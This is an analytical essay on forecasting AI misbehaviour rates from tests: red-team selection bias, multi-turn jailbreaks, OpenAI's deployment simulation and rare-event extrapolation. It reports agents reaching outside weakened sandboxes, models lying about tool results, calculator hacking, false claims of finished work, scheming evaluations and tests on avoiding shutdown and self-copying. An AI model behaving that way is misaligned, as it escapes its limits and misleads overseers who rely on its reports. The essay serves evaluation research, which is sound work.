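A 1% violation rate in use means odds of 1 to 99. If a red team is ten times as likely to pick any given task that causes a violation as one that doesn't, the test odds are 10 to 99 and the test rate is 9.2%. If someone trims the suite so that tasks that cause violations are only a fifth as likely to be in it as other tasks, the test rate for the same agent is 0.2%.

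Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because it only gives the evaluators a more precise estimate of the rate in tests, not the rate in use. Their 4% rate on long tasks would mean a rate of 0.8% in use if *s* were 5, and 7.7% if *s* were one half.

Test designers often choose difficult cases on purpose. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, which the company retired in January 2025, used 1,000 human-written prompts, almost all designed to provoke harmful responses. Scale AI distinguished harmful responses that users provoke deliberately from those that an innocent user might come across by accident, so the leaderboard was not meant to estimate how often ordinary users see harmful responses.

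Anthropic's Siren test shows how much the design of a scenario can affect the rate. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes agents doing routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, or closed computing environments, with something useful to the task left outside. Across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent Claude models looked outside the sandbox, or accessed or tried to access what was there, 21% to 32% of the time. When the standing instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. To estimate a deployment rate from these results, a developer would need to know how often customers leave a gap like this and how many of them write down the rules.

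Leaving out test questions can also make a model look safer than it is. Kaur's comparison includes a Chinese-language version of SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. Its makers removed questions containing highly sensitive keywords because the filters on commercial AI services could have blocked them. If models do worse on those questions, removing them makes the scores too high.

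Kaur also compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. On a measure of textual similarity, prompts in the two sets scored about 0.18 with one another and about 0.06 with the real queries. The sets therefore don't represent ordinary use, but they might still resemble real attackers' requests. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests and thinks building one should take priority over enlarging the existing benchmarks.

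The narrowest-class rule can make selection bias worse. If a red team writes 50 tasks designed as traps for a production database, those tasks form the narrowest class available, so the evaluators would give the customer a rate based on traps. The partial-pooling formula treats those 50 runs as ordinary draws and gives them more weight than the ten runs that nobody designed as traps. Under Carnap's requirement, evaluators must take into account that a red team wrote the tasks, but they can't correct the rate for this unless they can estimate *s*.

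The problem is much easier when testers select tasks by a feature they recorded. For example, if they ran a disproportionate number of long tasks but chose randomly among the long ones, reweighting by length corrects the mix. Reweighting doesn't work if they also chose the long tasks that looked most likely to go wrong. The evaluators can estimate *s* by testing a random sample of real tasks alongside the red team's. If the agent fails 9.2% of the red team's tasks and 1% of the random ones, *s* is about 10. The evaluators could apply that figure to a later suite only if the red team still chose tasks in the same way. With a random sample large enough to estimate *s*, they would also hardly need the red team's tasks to estimate the ordinary failure rate.

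Difficult tests are more useful for telling safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur gives a hypothetical example of an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 9. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to produce the same change for a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure would lower the odds only by a factor of 1.5. So evaluators learn little from a high attack success rate unless they also know how often the same attack succeeds against an acceptable model.

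### Tests that stop after one message

Single-prompt tests are often chosen because they are easy to run and score, but they cover only the start of a conversation. In a passage that Ryan quotes, Anthropic warned that people get harmful information out of a model step by step, so a good answer to the first message doesn't guarantee a good answer to the fifth.

In one of Anthropic's examples, described by Business Standard, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Over several messages it becomes clear that the user is planning a romance scam, though each question could look harmless on its own. Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model writes, then failing the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

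Part of the gap between single-message tests and conversation tests arises because a conversation gives the model more chances to fail. In an earlier post on protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.7% of single messages involving a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. If a conversation contained five such messages and the responses were independent, at least one response would be inappropriate in about 6% of conversations. Real messages aren't independent, because a user who is refused can adapt the next request to the last answer. The 98.7% therefore can't be converted into a rate for conversations without further tests.

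In tests by the technology company Cisco, single-prompt results poorly predicted how often longer attacks succeeded. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco tested 15 models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks over several turns. The success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% over several turns, and the rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose about ninefold, to nearly 25%. But the rate against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from 34% to 8%. For eight of the 15 models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points.

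So evaluators can't just multiply a single-prompt rate by a constant. The result for Nova 2 Lite also suggests that the two sets of attacks differed in more than length, since an attacker with several turns could start with the prompt that works on its own. Because both sets contain only attacks, neither gives the failure rate in ordinary conversations, whether short or long.

A test that rewards refusal leaves a different gap, because a model that refused every question about suicide would score well but fail to direct a person in crisis to help. Anthropic recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has separate sections for harmful requests, harmless requests, harder versions of both, and conversations of several turns. Separate results let a customer see which kinds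 of use the developer tested, but a combined score would hide this.

### Situations nobody listed

To calculate the bounds for database tasks, the evaluators had to know that such tasks exist and how common they are. They might not have thought of other uses, such as leaving the agent running overnight with nobody to approve its commands or connecting it to a payroll system. Although they can't estimate the violation rate in situations they haven't thought of, they can estimate what share of use falls into them.

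The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who also proved the theorem about free evidence. They developed it while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. It estimates the missing mass, the total probability of everything that doesn't appear in a sample. The estimate is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, divided by the size of the sample:

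estimated missing mass = *N*₁/*n*

Suppose the developer draws 1,000 requests at random from the logs of an earlier agent and sorts them by kind. If 30 kinds appear only once, about 3% of future requests should be of kinds that aren't in the sample.

This works because the requests are all independent draws from the same use, so a request removed from the sample is just like a new one arriving after the other 999. Of the 1,000 requests, 30 are the only one of their kind, so a request removed at random has a 3% chance of being a kind that the other 999 don't include. On average, the formula gives exactly the missing mass after *n* − 1 requests, which is almost the same as after *n*.

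*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's expected squared error for *n* requests is at most about 0.62/*n*. Its typical error is therefore at most about 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 requests and 0.8 points for 10,000. When the missing mass is small, the estimate can still be wrong by a large factor. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator's error is guaranteed to become small relative to the missing mass, however large the sample.

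Good and Turing's method needs a random sample of real use, and a test suite isn't one. The coding agent's suite has four kinds of task, each with at least ten runs. No kind appears only once, so the formula gives a missing mass of zero, but only because the evaluators chose to repeat every kind of task. If a red team were told never to repeat an idea, every test would be the only one of its kind, and the formula would give 100%.

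The answer also depends on how finely the requests are sorted. Nearly all of them will be unique if only identically worded requests count as the same kind, but none will be if the only kinds are "chat" and "tools". The evaluators therefore have to group requests on which they expect the agent to behave similarly, which again means choosing a reference class. Logs from an earlier agent also don't include requests that users will make only once they have a better agent.

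Even a good estimate gives only the total share of use that the unseen kinds make up. If that share is 3%, the violation rate within it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the 1.1% forecast for the whole deployment mix becomes a range of about 1.1% to 4.1%.

Evaluators can also count only the kinds they care about. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses this version to estimate the chance of finding a new "interesting" item. If 1,000 logged runs of the new agent contained four types of violation that each occurred once, the chance of a new type in the next run would be about 0.4%. This figure would be more useful to the developer, but it requires logs of the new agent in real use, which don't exist before release.

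### Which rule suits which gap

| Gap in the suite | What does better | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Few tests of the target case | Total evidence, through partial pooling | The rates in similar groups are close enough. With 10 runs against 200, borrowing alone wins up to a difference of about 6 points. With a larger difference, use the narrowest class. |
| No tests of the target case | Total evidence, reported with bounds | Someone can defend a limit on how far the untested rate differs from the others. Otherwise, report only the bounds. |
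| Tests selected by a recorded feature | Reweighting, then either rule | Every kind of task in deployment has enough tests, and selection within each kind was random. |
| Tests selected by how likely they were to cause or avoid a failure | Neither rule | Evaluators need to know how strongly selection favoured failures, or else test a random sample of real tasks. |
| Situations nobody listed | Neither rule | A random sample of real use gives the share of unseen situations, but not the violation rate in them. |

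## Forecasts checked against behaviour after release

For several of these gaps, evaluators need a random sample of real use. A company with an earlier model on the market already has one. OpenAI uses such samples in a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues forecast how often new models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the models' behaviour after release.

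### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search these responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
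4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for grading each one, and count. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were mainly kinds of disallowed content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were ways of misleading the user, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The researchers left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the main results describe ordinary chat, not the work the database customer has in mind.

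GPT-5 graded both the simulated and the real responses. If it consistently missed some kind of lie, the rates measured before and after release would both omit those lies and could still match. The study therefore tests how well the researchers predicted the rate of misbehaviour that GPT-5 would detect, which may differ from the true rate.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first reuses the previous model's real rates. The second, available only for disallowed content, is based on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Models fail on these prompts far more often than on ordinary ones, so the researchers fitted a line relating test results to real rates for three earlier models and used it to convert GPT-5.4's test results into a forecast.

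### Predicting the direction of change

In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

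The comparison of 12 with seven somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation gets nine out of ten right and the difficult prompts get seven. The 13 cases also aren't independent. In each of the three releases, all but one of these categories moved in the same direction, so a method that detected only the general trend would get most of them right.

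### Predicting the rate

Forecast rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across 60 pairs of forecast and outcome, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios instead of differences.

That correlation overstates how accurate the forecasts are, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model. Any forecast that gets this ordering roughly right will correlate well with the outcomes. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

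The table gives rates per 100,000 responses for some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts.

| Behaviour | Real rate | Simulation | Previous model | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | – |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | – |
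| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | – |

The simulation did not predict better than the assumption that nothing would change. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test of whether it was better gave *p* = 0.66. The scoring rule penalises a forecast more heavily the less probable it made the observed count, so a few large errors can decide the result. Fabricated facts worsened the simulation's score most, followed by calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold, but it predicted almost exactly a tripling in the rate of lying about tools.

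Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours the previous-rate forecast. The simulation was closer than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. But the previous rate is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second, so the pattern partly follows from how the researchers formed the groups.

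A developer also can't form those groups before release, because it can see only where the simulation predicts a change. In the published figures, the simulated rate differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and it was closer to the outcome than GPT-5.2's rate in only four of them. So a large predicted change justified investigating the category, but not yet believing the simulated rate.

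### What the researchers fixed in advance

The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found two errors, both favouring the simulation. They had miscalculated the difficult-prompt estimates, and they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

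| Version of the forecasts | Closer than previous rates | Closer than difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (*p* = 0.13) |
| 20 April, before inspecting outcomes | 12 of 20 (*p* = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006) |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047) |

The researchers say that the last comparison with difficult prompts doesn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts made before release didn't convincingly beat either alternative. To their credit, the researchers published all three versions. The simulation is probably better than difficult prompts at estimating rates, but nobody has shown that it is better than last year's numbers.

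### The forecasts as reference classes

Williams and colleagues don't discuss reference classes, but their comparison can be read as a case of two overlapping ones. One class is model behaviour in real use, for which the evidence comes from the previous model, and the other is the new model's behaviour, for which the evidence comes from difficult prompts. The new model's behaviour in real use belongs to both classes, but it can't be observed before release. Deployment simulation is an attempt to create that overlap artificially, much as Reichenbach would have advised, except that it uses a copy of the real setting.

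On this reading, each of the simpler forecasts fails where one would expect. The previous model's record can't reflect anything the new model does differently, so it missed the jump in lying about tools. Forecasts from the difficult prompts suffer from selection. The published rates give the earlier factor *s*, which relates the odds of failure in tests to the odds in use, as about 1,160 for GPT-5 on hate but only about 120 for GPT-5.2 on the same kind of prompts. A correction learned from earlier models is unreliable if *s* varies that much. When GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, the fitted line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, a sixteenth of the real rate.

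Under the total-evidence approach, a developer would combine the forecasts. Williams and colleagues scored each one separately and didn't test a combination, but their published figures allow a rough check using the simple average of the simulated rate and GPT-5.2's real rate for each GPT-5.4 category. On the study's own scoring rule, the average's shortfall from a perfect forecast is 28% smaller than that of GPT-5.2's real rates and 47% smaller than that of the simulation. Almost all of the gain comes from the three categories where one of the two forecasts was badly wrong. The typical error is a factor of 1.70, barely better than 1.75 for the simulation and 1.80 for GPT-5.2's real rates. This calculation was made in hindsight on one release, so somebody would have to register such an average before a future release to find out whether it helps.

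A developer could also combine them by multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later release, compares simulations of the new and old models so that flaws common to both simulations cancel out. Suppose an earlier version of the coding agent committed violations in 3% of real database tasks and 2% of simulated ones, and the new agent does so in 1% of simulated ones. The forecast would be 3% × 1/2, or 1.5%.

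For harassment, this correction would have given 54 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the real rate of 63 than the simulation's 37. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content with the necessary figures, it would have reduced the typical error from a factor of 1.48 to 1.39. But it assumes that the simulation distorts both models' behaviour equally, which would be false if the new model used its tools differently.

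### Where the errors came from

The simulation can go wrong because the copied environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since the sample. To separate these errors, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it continue GPT-5.4 conversations as well as the older GPT-5.2 ones. This gives three rates for each behaviour: the real rate, the simulated rate on current conversations, and the simulated rate on old conversations. The first two differ only because of the environment. The last two differ only because of the conversations. The full error is the product of the two ratios:

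old simulated / real = (old simulated / current simulated) × (current simulated / real)

The two ratios can point in opposite directions and partly cancel. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was 21-fold, so differences in the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in that case. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they sampled responses through different software from that used to serve ChatGPT. They have since changed this.

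This is encouraging, because engineers can repair a copied environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask next year. But the small error from changed conversations applies only to a few months of ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that forecasts would stay accurate if a model gained a major new ability or tool.

The researchers are less sure how far back to sample. A long window covers more kinds of use and evens out seasonal changes, but recent conversations should be more like future ones. They chose a long window and later thought a short one might have been better. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also changed the standing instructions during these periods, so not all of the weekly variation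 came from users. The researchers didn't compare forecasts from old and recent data, so the advice to use recent conversations is plausible but untested.

The same variation weakens the previous-rate forecast, since "the previous model's rate" depends on which weeks one counts.

### Agents that use tools

Recreating the environment would be the hard part for the coding agent, because a task can involve hundreds of commands, each depending on files and services that have changed since the original run.

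Williams and colleagues avoided live systems by having another model simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given its coding agent, Codex. The simulating model could see the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only versions of network services. They then showed a third model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked which was real. When the simulating model had none of these aids, the third model chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. When it had all of them, the rate was 49.5%, and guessing would give 50%.

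When GPT-5.4 continued its own past tasks in this environment, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use. This is a good check on the environment, but it isn't a forecast, because the model and tasks were the same. Williams and colleagues also made predictions for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but they don't report how often it misbehaved in real coding work after release. Looking real to another model is also a weak standard for a database task, because a simulated database could return plausible records and still get wrong the one dependency that makes a deletion dangerous.

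OpenAI already relies on the technique to compare models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An imperfect environment may matter less for a relative claim like this, as long as its flaws affect both models alike, but the customer with the database needs an absolute rate.

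### Forecasts from old public conversations

Outside evaluators can't sample OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), both at OpenAI, tested a public substitute called WildChat, a set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to older ChatGPT models if they agreed to the release of their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer models continue about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates in OpenAI's private data.

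For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was roughly a factor of three, even though the conversations were two to three years old. That is accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 100 responses from one that occurs once in 10,000, but of little use for deciding between 1% and 2%. Ninety-five per cent of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 in either direction, so an evaluator who forecast 10 violations per 100,000 responses should have allowed for between about one and about 110.

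Using the same data, Williams and colleagues found that WildChat also predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing WildChat with recent private conversations reduced the average error from a factor of 2.44 to 1.75. Neither Sheahan and Carroll nor Williams and colleagues tested a forecast that combined several kinds of evidence.

The predictions were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agentic use, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. They report errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. This is hard to reconcile with the average error they report for all eight categories of misalignment, a factor of 3.6, since six of those eight are the agentic ones. They may have averaged the errors in different ways. In a separate test that allows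 for sampling error, the predictions were also significantly worse for the agentic categories, so there is stronger evidence that they were worse than for how much worse they were.

The result is unsurprising given what WildChat contains. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Agentic work is a coverage gap in the sense used earlier, so 100,000 conversations of other kinds don't fill it. The "real" rates in this study also come from ChatGPT, where agentic tasks are less common than in Codex, so the error could be larger for a dedicated coding agent.

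External evaluators also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error of the misalignment forecasts only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the forecasts for concealed uncertainty got about three times worse.

### Predicting one test from another

Evaluators without field data can still measure how well they predict the results of new tests. Chan calls this a prediction evaluation in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a proposal published by the research organisation GovAI in April 2024. A developer sees the results of one set of tests and a description of a second set, and must predict how the model will do on the second set before running those tests. A judge then compares the predictions with the results. A developer that can't predict results on a slightly different test probably can't predict how the model will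 behave in the real world.

Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute. This is a useful baseline, and the previous-rate forecast served a similar purpose for OpenAI. He also warns that although underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it, a regulator who punished only underestimates would encourage developers to exaggerate. And he concedes that a developer who doubts its tests could run more of them without making any predictions.

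Passing such an evaluation would still not show that test results predict behaviour in use. Benchmark scores can be quite predictable from one another. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts the scores of newly released models from older models' scores and a few of the new model's own. For GPT-4.1, the median error was 7.3 points with one known score and 2.4 points with ten. But a developer could forecast every benchmark this well and still not know how often its agent deletes records, because the benchmarks don't measure that.

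Predicting the results of one safety test from another has gone less well. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) looked back at two sets of tests that the AI safety organisation built in 2024. The later set tested for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal by deceiving or undermining its developers or users. The earlier set tested for abilities that Apollo thought a model would need first, such as reasoning about its own situation and keeping track of what someone else knows. If Apollo was right, a model that did poorly on the earlier tests should not yet have been capable of scheming.

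Apollo ran both sets of tests on 22 models, 100 times per test. The earlier tests had low to medium predictive power, depending on the analysis. The easy versions were somewhat useful, but the hard versions were uninformative or misleading. Hard tasks often depended on one unexpected insight, such as noticing that a filter was altering the model's output, and even very capable models scored zero. A developer would have been wrong to take those zeros as reassurance. Apollo also looked for pairs of thresholds where a model scoring below the first on the earlier tests would score below the second on the scheming tests. The pairs with few misses often held almost trivially.

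Apollo calls this a research note and advises against drawing broad conclusions from it. The scheming tests measured both what models can do and what they are inclined to do, so the earlier tests of ability could not have predicted their results perfectly. Apollo recommends testing the capability of interest directly where possible, which agrees with the preference for the most similar tests. The findings also count against giving a related test much weight merely because there is a plausible explanation for why it should predict the capability of interest.

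*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, shows in more detail when results carry over. AI agents develop a solution using one set of data and are then scored on hidden conditions. On five of nine tasks whose development data resembled the hidden data, the development scores were at most 3.1 points too high. On another group of tasks, they were 67 to 70 points too high. The agents also had to forecast their own hidden scores. On this second group they expected 75 to 82 and got 24 to 33, so they anticipated only about a quarter of the drop. For the coding agent, this is a reason to be wary of asking the developer, or the agent itself, to guess an adjustment for untested conditions.

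### Evidence from outside OpenAI

Independent comparisons with real use are scarce and less precise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The study compares real answers with benchmark scores rather than forecast rates, so it can't show how far off a forecast would have been or which rule for choosing evidence would have reduced the error.

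Most of the evidence on numerical forecasts comes from one company, which builds the models, writes the grading instructions and holds the private conversations. Its researchers report results that count against their own method, which suggests they report honestly, but nobody else can repeat the central study.

OpenAI has also had trouble repeating this check. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 56 in 100,000 responses would break the harassment policy, and warned that the method was experimental and its estimates sometimes significantly biased. In July, the GPT-5.6 card said the simulation had changed too much to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with real use. Its own harassment forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000. But when OpenAI simulated both models the same way, it found no significant change in harassment, so most of the apparent sixfold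 improvement must come from the change in measurement. To keep forecasts checkable, a developer would have to preserve the old simulation and its grader until it has the real results, even after building a better version.

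## Behaviour too rare to appear in testing

OpenAI's forecasts cover behaviours common enough to turn up in a sample of conversations. Rarer failures still matter, because a deployed model handles far more requests than anyone can test. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 uses. The chance of not seeing it in 1,000 independent tests is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. In a million uses, though, it should occur about 100 times. Tests can miss the behaviour in this way even if they contain the same mix of situations as deployment.

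The coding agent's whole suite of 10,010 runs would have a 37% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 uses, and a 90% chance of missing one that occurs once in 100,000. From a clean test, evaluators can calculate the highest rate they can't rule out, but they can't determine the actual rate.

An average rate of 1 in 10,000 can also arise in different ways. Every request might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, or one request in 10,000 might cause a failure every time while the rest are safe. Evaluators would find the failure in the first case by repeating any request often enough, but in the second case repeating a safe request would never reveal it. Real behaviour is probably in between, with some requests much riskier than others, and that variation makes it possible to forecast failures that nobody has seen.

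### Elicitation probabilities

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's response to that query shows a given behaviour. A query is any input to the model, such as a question or a task. If the coding agent attempts one database task 1,000 times and commits three violations, that task's elicitation probability is about 0.3%. In a single attempt, the evaluators would probably have seen no violations, just as they would for a task with a probability of one in a billion.

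Repeating queries turns up failures that one attempt misses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely next word at every step. With 10,000 random samples per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Some of that increase may come from errors by the automatic judge, since a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the questions even if every answer were safe.

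Drawing that many samples takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly used a shortcut. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can calculate the probability of a fixed sentence without sampling any responses. For each topic, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a sentence containing harmful information, or of a keyword within it. This method misses every other way of giving the same information.

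Angell and colleagues measure the probability of harm more directly. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful response by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. A response a thousand times less likely from the original model counts as a thousandth of a response. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

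Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, used a related technique to estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion, but only on two small models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that such estimators can be biased or wrongly return zero in the rarest cases.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

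To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with *p* and spreads out the very small probabilities. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample. Averages of many independent draws usually tend towards a normal distribution, and maxima have a similar property. If the highest of *n* draws, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable distribution as *n* grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. For the Gumbel family, the chance of exceeding a score *x* is

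*S*(*x*) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(*x* − *μ*)/*β*))

Here *μ* sets the location and *β* the spread. When *x* is high, the inner exponential is a small number *ε*, and 1 − exp(−*ε*) is approximately *ε*. So log *S*(*x*) is approximately −(*x* − *μ*)/*β*, a straight line, and each equal increase in *x* reduces the fraction of queries scoring above *x* by about the same factor.

The forecast takes four steps:

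1. Measure the elicitation probabilities of *m* test queries, convert them to scores and rank them. The *i*-th highest score gets an estimated *S* of *i*/(*m* + 1).
2. Fit the line log *S* = *aψ* + *b* to the ten highest scores. The slope *a* is negative.
3. Find the score that one query in *n* should exceed, where *n* is the number of queries in deployment: *Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. (Jones and colleagues print *b* with the opposite sign, which seems to be a slip.)
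4. Convert that score back into a probability, exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

For example, suppose the evaluators could measure these probabilities for 1,000 database tasks. One task in 100 has a violation probability of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. A line through those two points gives the rest of the table.

| Number of tasks | Violation probability of the riskiest task |
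|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

If the evaluators had run each of the 1,000 tasks once, they would almost certainly have seen no violations. But the forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the riskiest of the 1,000 tasks had a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead, the forecast for a million tasks would be 1 in 780.

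Jones and colleagues give only a loose argument for expecting the Gumbel family. Training a model for longer reduces its errors in a regular way, and they suggest that searching more queries for the worst one is a similar kind of optimisation. So the main evidence for the straight line is how well it predicts.

### Behaviours tested and errors

The first experiments concerned misuse. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, then measured how likely Claude models were to give harmful information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000, so the simulated deployment was about 10 to 900 times as large as the test set.

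The second set concerned misaligned actions. The researchers wrote about 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model would choose the misaligned answer.

The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores and estimates the extreme values from it. The table converts the average log-scale errors into multiplicative factors.

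| Quantity forecast | Ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 47 | 235 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful output | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above 50% | 11 | 12,500 |

The method clearly beats the baseline, but its typical error, a factor of 47, is large. The error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 test queries to 22 with 1,000. About 72% of the method's forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. The highest probability in any one deployment depends partly on chance, so no method could predict it exactly.

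The chance of at least one harmful output can be high even when no single query is especially risky. If each of a million queries independently has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

Results were better in a smaller test that used repeated sampling and counted any response containing the keyword. Forecasts of the highest probability were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for the assumption that the highest value in the test set would not change. This test covered deployments of at most 10,000 queries, and many of the highest probabilities were already large, which left less room for error.

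For misaligned actions, forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. When no test prompt had exceeded 50%, the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the baseline, so the advantage was smaller where a developer would most need a forecast. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does in open-ended work.

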